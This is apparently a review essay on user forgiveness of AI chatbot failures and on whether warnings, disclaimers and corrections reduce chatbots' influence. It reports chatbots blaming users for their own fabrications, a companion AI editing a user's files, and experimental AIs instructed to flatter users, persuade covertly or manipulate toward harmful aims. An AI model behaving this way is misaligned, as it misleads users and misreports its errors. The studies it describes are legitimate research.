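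Other experiments suggest that people forgive a chatbot more readily if it is friendly. Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, studied failures in booking restaurant tables and doctors' appointments. People were less inclined to avoid the company afterwards if its chatbot was human-like, and less inclined still if the human-like chatbot was also sociable. They were most forgiving when the failure came from a human.

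### What an assistant tells users after it fails

Unlike most products, an assistant can apologise for a failure and explain it. The explanation may be wrong, and users who like the assistant may accept it more readily.

Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil. Its advice contradicted what they already knew, and their average trust in it fell from 5.35 to 3.19 on a seven-point scale. They then read a response that blamed either the AI doctor, for finding inaccurate information, or the patient, for not providing enough. The response also offered either facts or sympathy. Some participants saw the conversation in an ordinary chat window, and others saw a human-like doctor.

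The responses raised trust to 3.88 on average, restoring about a third of the trust lost through the mistake. The size of the recovery depended on the combination of blame and appearance.

| Average trust after the response | Ordinary chat window | Human-like doctor |
|---|---|---|
| The AI blamed itself | 3.96 | 4.01 |
| The AI blamed the patient | 3.49 | 4.06 |

Blaming the patient reduced trust in the ordinary chatbot but not in the human-like doctor. The most trusted of the eight versions was a human-like doctor that blamed the patient sympathetically (4.38). This is worrying, because neither a human-like appearance nor sympathy shows whether the patient really left something out.

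The experiment doesn't show that attached users would be misled, though, because participants had no history with this AI doctor and only read about its mistake. Overall, they trusted the human-like doctor 0.31 points more than the chat window, a small effect (d = 0.25).

Explanations were also popular in *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), which had 162 people choose between chatbot apologies for three mistakes: giving the wrong time for a reservation, inventing an academic reference, and suggesting nursing and teaching to a woman who liked solving problems. Participants generally preferred an apology with an explanation to a bare "I'm sorry". After the sexist career advice, they preferred one that acknowledged the harm, and some thought the explanation, which mentioned biased training data, was an excuse.

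An explanation that users welcome can still give them reason to trust the assistant less. The chatbot said it gave the wrong time because it had overlooked a time zone, a mistake users can prevent by stating the time zone. It said it invented the reference because it generates text from patterns without checking it. If that is true, it will invent references again, so a user who feels reassured has misunderstood the explanation.

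Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it gave the wrong time than after it invented a reference or gave sexist advice. Many valued an apology for helping them understand what had gone wrong, which suggests they cared about more than politeness.

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people who worked with a robot were impressed when it noticed and corrected its mistake, and annoyed when it carried on as if nothing had happened. Correcting a mistake is better evidence of competence than apologising for it, because a robot that can't do the task can still apologise.

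Sometimes the assistant blames the user. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. One user complained that when ChatGPT was caught making something up, it replied that the user had misunderstood. Another argued with it over a series of errors, and reported that it admitted them only after Google's Gemini had checked screenshots of the conversation. The study found these discussions by searching for words related to sycophancy, so it can't show how often this happens. Both users knew they were right. Someone who trusted ChatGPT more than their own memory might have accepted the blame, and so would not have posted a complaint.

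### When users blame their own prompt

Some people blame the user even when the assistant doesn't encourage them to. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants to explain their reactions, about 12% blamed the wrong reservation time on something the user had done, such as giving unclear instructions, but only 4% did so for the invented reference. Most people place the blame elsewhere. In one of Shi and colleagues' imagined conversations, the chatbot did not reveal how it had reached its answer. Thirteen participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and two the user.

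The user is sometimes at fault. Suppose one of Marcus's colleagues asks the school's assistant for a quiz on "the revolution" and gets one on the French Revolution, when her class is studying the Russian one. She should have said which revolution she meant. But if she asks for a quiz on the Russian Revolution and the answer sheet gives the wrong year, her wording didn't cause the mistake.

Marcus might tell her in both cases that she needs to write better prompts. If he credits the assistant with every success and blames the prompt for every failure, no failure his colleagues report can lower his opinion of the assistant. The excuse is also flattering to him, because he is proud of his own prompts.

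Marcus could rewrite the prompt to try to prove that the original wording caused the error. This is a poor test because an assistant can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose it fails at a certain task 30% of the time, whatever the wording. After a failure, a rewritten prompt has a 70% chance of working, and at least one of three rewrites will work about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). Marcus will nearly always find a version that works and conclude that the original wording was to blame. For a fair test, he would have to run the old and new prompts many times each and compare how often they fail.

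Even when the excuse is true, it doesn't make the assistant more reliable for the person using it. For Marcus's colleague, reliability depends on how often the assistant works with the prompts she actually writes. She also needs to know that an answer is wrong before she can try to improve the prompt, so better wording is least likely to help her on subjects she knows little about.

Users often can't tell who is at fault, as Anthis and colleagues point out. One of the ten women interviewed for *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) had built an AI companion that kept choosing the wrong tools. She suspected the length of her prompt, the model itself, or an overload of information. She changed the prompt and removed some of the tools, but never found the cause. Even so, she eventually lost patience and began to talk less to Claude and more to GPT.

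People who do blame themselves may also use the assistant less. In four studies, Huang, Laporte and colleagues (*Falling out with AI-buddies*, 2025) compared people who saw an AI assistant as a partner with people who saw it as a servant. When the assistant failed, those who saw it as a partner were more likely to blame themselves, because they felt it had become an extension of them. But they were less willing to use it again, because the failure made them feel less capable. Highlighting the AI's ability to learn reduced these effects.

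This seems to conflict with the Shanghai experiment, in which the friendly chatbot lost less trust than the servant, but the two studies measured different things. Self-blame does more to preserve users' opinion of an assistant than their willingness to keep using it. A user can blame themselves for the chatbot's errors and still give up on it.

### Failures that hurt attached users more

Researchers have mostly used interviews to learn how people with a lasting bond react. For *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, de Ruiter (2026) interviewed 11 people twice each, all of whom regarded a companion on Replika or ChatGPT as an important part of their lives. One woman, whom de Ruiter calls Sabrina, didn't hold it against ChatGPT when it forgot things, because she knew which conversations it could and couldn't remember. She was less forgiving of her husband, because his forgetting suggested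 that he hadn't been paying attention.

De Ruiter argues that Sabrina was excusing the chatbot rather than forgiving it. Forgiving someone means accepting that they did wrong and letting go of the resentment, whereas excusing them means deciding that they weren't to blame.

Sabrina's excuse rests on an accurate idea of how ChatGPT works and lets her predict what it will forget next time, so it involves no resistance to evidence. Another woman, Georgia, sometimes got angry when her companion told her untrue things. She then reminded herself that its main goal was to strengthen their relationship, and gave it "a lot of leeway that I wouldn't give a human". If she is right about its goal, she has a good reason to doubt whatever it says to please her, but the interviews don't show whether she does.

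Hurtful remarks were harder to excuse. When an AI companion said something disparaging to Chloe, a married woman in her forties, she asked whether it really saw her like that. She could have pressed a button to get a different reply, but didn't, because she felt she was talking to someone. Her attachment made the failure worse, since someone who used the same chatbot only for work would probably have pressed the button.

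Users may also be upset when the assistant's whole character changes, as Replika's users were when the company removed erotic role play. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) found that Reddit posts after the change expressed more grief and more anger at the company, and mentioned refunds more often.

Vidler and Middleweek (2026) suggest in *Companion AI and Ethical Design* that even ordinary bugs may hurt attached users emotionally. They used keywords to sort 14,081 posts and comments about Replika from 2017 to 2020, and found intimate language in half of them. But their list of intimate phrases included "I love", which would also match "I love the new update". On average, posts with intimate language were more positive in tone than posts about functional errors. The study shows that people discussed bugs and affection in the same forum, but it is weak evidence that the bugs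 damaged the affection.

A human-like manner can also backfire. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on how machines apologise, describes an experiment in which an agent responded to a serious failure with humour. People reacted badly, especially when the agent was more human-like. Loyalty to ordinary brands may have a similar effect, since loyal customers can feel more betrayed than others when they blame the company for a disaster.

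The evidence is mixed on whether closeness makes people more tolerant of incompetence and less tolerant of coldness, with dishonesty somewhere in between. The friendly investment adviser, Sabrina and Chloe fit this pattern. But in Huang and colleagues' studies, people were less willing to return to an AI they saw as a partner, even when it had only failed to provide a service, and Georgia made allowances for untruths. Participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' apology experiment lost more trust over an invented reference than over a wrong time, but the experiment did not compare attached users with others.

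The same failure can also belong to more than one category. Sabrina regarded forgetting as a technical limit. One woman Feng and colleagues interviewed also knew it was an engineering problem, but still felt hurt when her companion failed to remember her. How a user interprets a failure therefore seems to matter at least as much as the kind of failure. To separate these effects, researchers would have to show several kinds of failure to attached and unattached users of the same assistant, and none of these experiments did.

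Attached users' feelings also don't reliably predict what they do next. Another woman in Feng and colleagues' study said that bugs in her companion affected her mood a little but not the relationship, and she left some of the bugs unrepaired. A third stopped using her companion for a time after its personality changed and her attempts to repair it failed. A fourth discovered that hers had altered files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. She kept the companion but changed its permissions so that it could read her files but not edit them.

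## Whether warnings and corrections work less well on attached users

A warning about a chatbot is harder to accept than a failure the user sees herself, such as the chatbot deleting her files, because she has to take someone else's word that it may fail. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, argues that a bond with a chatbot may be the strongest obstacle to judging its answers dispassionately. If so, warnings should change attached users' minds less than other people's. Several good experiments now show which warnings about AI work, but their participants were talking to a chatbot that was new to them, rather than one they were already attached to.

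### Warning people that a chatbot flatters them

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to show users a banner saying that a chatbot may agree with them even when they are wrong. For example, Dana might read and believe such a banner on her companion chatbot, then tell the chatbot about her quarrel with her sister.

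Each of their 2,610 participants thought of a real dispute they had been in, such as one over excluding someone, and discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. About a quarter of the participants saw no banner, and the rest saw one throughout the conversation. For another quarter, it read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third group's banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the last group's added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

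The banner that said only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Both warnings about flattery lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but the effects were small. Trust in its honesty and ethics fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the plainer warning and 0.16 with the harsher one. Trust in its competence and ratings of its objectivity each fell by 0.11 with either warning. People were also slightly less inclined to use it again.

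Yet the warnings did not reliably change what people thought about their dispute. Participants who saw a warning banner were about as sure they had been right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as those who saw no banner.

People can think less of an adviser and still follow the advice. If the chatbot reminds Dana that she drove their mother to every hospital appointment last year, that remains true however little she trusts the chatbot. A warning weakens only what she accepted on trust, so she can still repeat the chatbot's other arguments to herself. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may also work through feelings. Their warnings did not significantly reduce how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and feeling understood is part of what draws people back to a sycophantic AI. People may also believe a warning about flattery but assume it applies to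 somebody else.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that mattered, and decided to call a label ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement that large. They could not rule it out for either flattery warning's effect on people's sense of being right. The warnings lowered that sense by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09, but the true reductions could be as large as 0.19 and 0.20. These estimates are also close to the 0.11 by which the same warnings lowered ratings of objectivity, so the difference between the warnings' effects on opinion and on influence may partly be chance.

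The evidence is firmer on people's willingness to make amends. The harsher warning lowered trust but left this willingness almost unchanged. The researchers could rule out an improvement of 0.10 or more for the harsher warning, but not quite for the plainer one.

Every participant talked to a sycophantic model, so the experiment can't show how much of the flattery's influence the warnings removed. They probably removed little of it. In an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to an agreeable AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who talked to a disapproving one. If ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would be only 0.3 points.

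### Warnings that reduced a chatbot's influence

Other warnings have changed people's beliefs as well as their opinion of the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that promoted one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by an average of 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying that the chatbot was AI. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to change the user's opinion without admitting it.

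The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. When asked afterwards who they had talked to, 98% of the people who saw no label said it was an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of them wrongly remembered seeing a label.

The fuller notice told people something they could not have known, but about a fifth of them could not recall it at the end of the survey. If the notice had no effect on those who forgot it, it reduced the shift among the rest by about 8.6 points, compared with about 6.7 points for the whole group. A warning can therefore seem less effective than it is when some people don't take it in, even if nobody resists it.

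Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tried a more general warning. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their opinion on a political question and then talked to an AI that mostly argued against their view. Before the conversation, some read a warning, a few sentences long, that language models can sound confident when wrong, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

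Across the two experiments, such warnings reduced the AI's effect on people's opinions by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. The effect was small to begin with. When the researchers combined the raw differences instead of the percentages, warned people's opinions had moved about two points less on a 100-point scale. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole.

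Here the AI's influence fell and trust did not, which is almost the reverse of what Ibrahim and colleagues found. But the two teams asked about different kinds of trust. Someone who learns that one chatbot has an agenda has little reason to think worse of every other AI product.

The largest effect came from an interface that pointed out manipulation as it happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI for advice on a topic of their choice. The AI had a hidden, harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

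About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. For the others, a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative interrupted the conversation after the AI's third reply. From then on, a small tag appeared under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users who clicked a tagged reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be working on them, and the motive it might serve.

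People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the AI's aim in the ordinary chat window, and 3.3 points with the tags and explanations, a difference of half a standard deviation. People who saw the tags also trusted the AI's intentions much less (d = 0.84) and were less inclined to act on its advice (d = 0.52). Here too, people's opinion of the AI changed more than their intended behaviour, though both changed substantially.

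No company could offer this protection today, because it depended on the researchers making the AI choose its tactic before writing each reply. The interface read that plan, so it did not have to detect the tactic. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

### Why some warnings work better than others

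The successful warnings probably worked because they were specific, arrived in time, and were about the conversation people were having. The manipulation tags had all three qualities, and the notice that quoted the chatbot's instructions was extremely specific.

In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, a specific warning worked about as well as a general one. Some participants read only the general warning, while others also learned which side the AI would argue. The general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both estimates are imprecise, so the specific warning may still work slightly better.

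The timing of a warning may matter more. After the conversations in Smith and colleagues' experiment, the researchers told everyone about the AI's hidden aim. People who had used the ordinary chat window then lowered their intention to act on its advice from 4.24 to 3.63 on a seven-point scale, which was still higher than the 3.23 that people with the tags had reported before this disclosure. Learning about manipulation during a conversation therefore seems to help more than learning about it afterwards. But lateness can't be why the flattery warnings did so little, since they were on screen from the start.

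Perhaps the difference is that people who heed a warning about flattery have to doubt an opinion they already hold and would like to keep. Orchinik and Rand's AI usually argued against what participants already believed, so those who heeded the warning could keep their original opinion. Dana would probably find it easier to resist a chatbot that told her she had neglected her mother than one that told her she had done more than her share.

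No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by having an AI defend some users' actions in a dispute and criticise others', and warning both groups that the AI was instructed to take the side it took. If the explanation is right, warnings about flattery will have little effect even on people who feel no attachment to the chatbot, so weak effects on attached users would not be enough to show that attachment is the cause.

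The successful warnings may also have made people too skeptical. An AI that argues for a policy can give people accurate facts they didn't know, and a warning that halves its influence may lead them to ignore those facts too. In all three of these persuasion experiments, the AI had instructions to change people's minds, so none shows whether warned people can tell a manipulative AI from an honest one.

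### Disclaimers that users may stop noticing

Instead of warnings like these, most chatbot users see only a line of small print, in the same place every day, saying that AI can make mistakes. Designers worry about "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a familiar message.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) reports signs of banner blindness among 52 people, but the evidence is weak. Each participant read roughly ten short paragraphs of general information about finance, medicine or AI. Some had a disclaimer in small type, in bold type or in a banner at the top, and others had none. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. For the AI paragraphs, the average rating was 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer.

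A difference of 0.01 is too small to mean anything. The second number also shows that the question didn't work, because people reported being moderately influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect overall. Banner blindness should develop over weeks of seeing the same message, which a short survey can't reproduce.

One of Todkar's participants said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information. This would be a sensible reaction to a disclaimer that appeared only on doubtful answers, but not to one that appears under every answer.

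Almost 98% of the participants who saw only Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's prominent new AI label remembered it afterwards, so the label failed for some reason other than being overlooked. The researchers acknowledge that even their more successful notice might lose its effect as people got used to it.

If people respond less to a warning each time they see it, heavy users will respond least because they have seen it most often. They are also the users most likely to be attached. A study could then find that attached users ignore the warning even if attachment isn't the cause. To rule this out, researchers would have to show users a warning that none of them had seen before.

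### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some laws require a different kind of warning, aimed at users' attachment. New York requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't a person and "is unable to feel human emotion" (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*). The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) requires a clear notice that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, but it requires reminders every three hours only for users the company knows are minors. An earlier draft would have required the reminders for everyone, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

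The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in February 2026 that reminders that a chatbot isn't human could fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case. People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companion isn't human, but become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so reminding these users that the chatbot isn't human could strengthen their attachment.

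Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human might also hurt them. Some people who get comfort from a chatbot are sad that it isn't a person, and an isolated user could feel more alone when told that their only companion isn't human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts, because a user might wish to join the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

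This argument comes from an opinion paper, not a trial of reminders. Its premise that users already know what is in the reminder is well supported when the message is only that the chatbot isn't human. New York's reminder also states that the AI can't feel human emotion. Some attached users describe their AI as conscious, so they might dispute this claim or not have considered it.

The claim that reminders could deepen attachment is more doubtful than the claim that they could cause distress. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, and confide in it for that reason, it isn't obvious why hearing it again would make them confide more. But a fact someone already knows can hurt each time it is mentioned. A man who knows that his wife is dead could still be upset by a notification saying so every three hours.

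Experiments on labels give only indirect evidence about either risk. The AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot, and the "not human" banner in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment did not significantly change how cared for people felt. These results suggest that such messages neither weaken nor strengthen people's feelings during a short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. No experiment appears to have tested the reminders on people who already had an AI companion.

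If a reminder upset Dana, that would be a sign that she had understood it and that it mattered to her, not that she was resisting it. An attached user could therefore react more strongly to a warning than anyone else and still keep using the chatbot.

### Do corrections make loyal people more certain?

A correction, unlike these warnings, identifies a particular claim as false. People who expect loyal users to ignore corrections often cite the "backfire effect", in which a correction makes someone believe the false claim more strongly.

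The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler proposed in 2010 that a correction can strengthen a false belief in people inclined to hold it. They had students read an invented news article in which President George W. Bush implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some versions added a correction, based on an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who did not.

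Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who argue against an unwelcome correction may think of so many objections that they become more convinced of their original view. By the same reasoning, a loyal user might trust an assistant more after reading that it had given dangerous advice.

Later research mostly failed to find the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 people. They deliberately included divisive political issues, on which people should be most likely to resist correction. None of the corrections backfired. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, though the improvement often fades.

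A correction is therefore unlikely to make most attached users trust a false answer more, but it could still work less well on them than on others. People often use "backfire" loosely for both outcomes, but a correction that reduces attached users' trust in a false answer half as much as it reduces other people's has still helped them.

In 2024, the psychologists Cameron Martel and David Rand found that fact-checkers' warnings worked less well on people who trusted fact-checkers less. They combined 21 experiments in which a total of 14,133 people judged true and false news posts, with or without warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. They reduced willingness to share false posts by 24.7% on average, and by 16.7% in the least trusting group.

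So the warnings still worked on the beliefs of the people most inclined to dismiss them, but only about half as well. Something similar could have happened with GPT-4o, since many of its defenders were furious with OpenAI and might have discounted whatever the company said about the model's risks. A warning from someone they trusted, such as a doctor or another user, might have worked better.

However, Martel and Rand measured distrust of fact-checkers, not affection for what the fact-checkers warned about. Someone can love a chatbot and still trust its critics. The warnings were also attached to particular posts, so they resemble a correction to one answer more than a banner about everything an assistant writes. Most people lose very little by accepting that a news post is false, whereas accepting a correction might mean Dana has to apologise to her sister.

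### Whether anyone has tested attachment

None of these experiments on AI reports a test of whether warnings work less well on attached users or on people who have used AI more. Several teams collected data that would have allowed a rough test. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with AI. Orchinik and Rand measured trust in AI before the conversation. Smith and colleagues asked how often people used AI, how much they relied on it for advice and how far they trusted it, but reported only that the effect of the tags did not vary significantly by topic.

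Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether people reacted differently depending on their prior support for the policy. Knowing the chatbot's instructions did not increase anger, or the inclination to argue back, significantly more among opponents of the policy than among supporters. But this test concerned loyalty to a policy rather than to an assistant, and it measured reactions to the chatbot, not how much people's opinions changed.

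The closest evidence on attachment comes from Zhang and Sreepada's survey. People who saw AI as risky tended to trust it less, but this association was weaker among attached people. That pattern would be expected if attachment made warnings less effective, though no one in the survey received a warning.

Even a careful test would probably have missed all but a large difference. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. To compare a warned group with an unwarned group of the same size, they then need about

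people = 31.4 / d²

where d is the size of the warning's effect. For an effect of 0.15, this comes to about 1,400 people, or 700 in each group, which is what Ibrahim and colleagues planned for.

Finding out whether attachment changes the effect takes four times as many people for a difference of a given size, if half of the participants are attached:

people = 125.6 / (difference between the two effects)²

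Suppose a warning has an average effect of 0.15, and the effect differs by half that amount, 0.075, between attached and unattached people. It might be about 0.19 for unattached people and 0.11 for attached ones. Detecting this difference would take about 22,000 people, 16 times as many as detecting the average effect. The sample must be four times larger because the study compares two effects, and four times larger again because the difference is half the size of the average effect.

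| Average effect of the warning | Effect on unattached people | Effect on attached people | People needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.11 | about 22,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | about 1,400 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 | about 2,000 |

An ordinary experiment, with about 1,400 people, could detect whether attachment makes users completely immune to the warning. It would be too small to detect the more plausible effect, in which attached users take in the warning but respond to it somewhat less.

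These figures assume that half of the participants are attached, but emotional attachment to AI is much less common. If one participant in ten were attached, detecting the 0.075 difference would take about 62,000 people. Researchers would do better to recruit attached users deliberately, for example through companion apps, and match them with people who use the same product just as much but are not attached to it.

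Researchers could also use a stronger warning. The manipulation tags had an average effect of 0.50, and if attachment changed an effect of that size by half, about 2,000 people would be enough to detect the change. With 488 people, Smith and colleagues could have reliably detected only a difference about as large as the tags' whole average effect. Asking people for their opinions before the conversation as well as after it would reduce the number of people needed. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people's earlier opinions accounted for roughly half of the variation in their later ones, and removing that much variation would roughly halve the required sample.

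Researchers can't assign people to be attached, so even a large sample would leave some problems unsolved. Suppose Dana has had hundreds of conversations with her chatbot and has checked many of its factual claims. If she discounts a warning that those claims are often wrong, she may have good reason. A warning about something she can't learn from using the chatbot, such as who can read her conversations, would be more revealing. If she doubted an accurate warning about her own chatbot's privacy but believed an equally well-supported one about a chatbot she had never used, her experience of good answers would not justify the difference.
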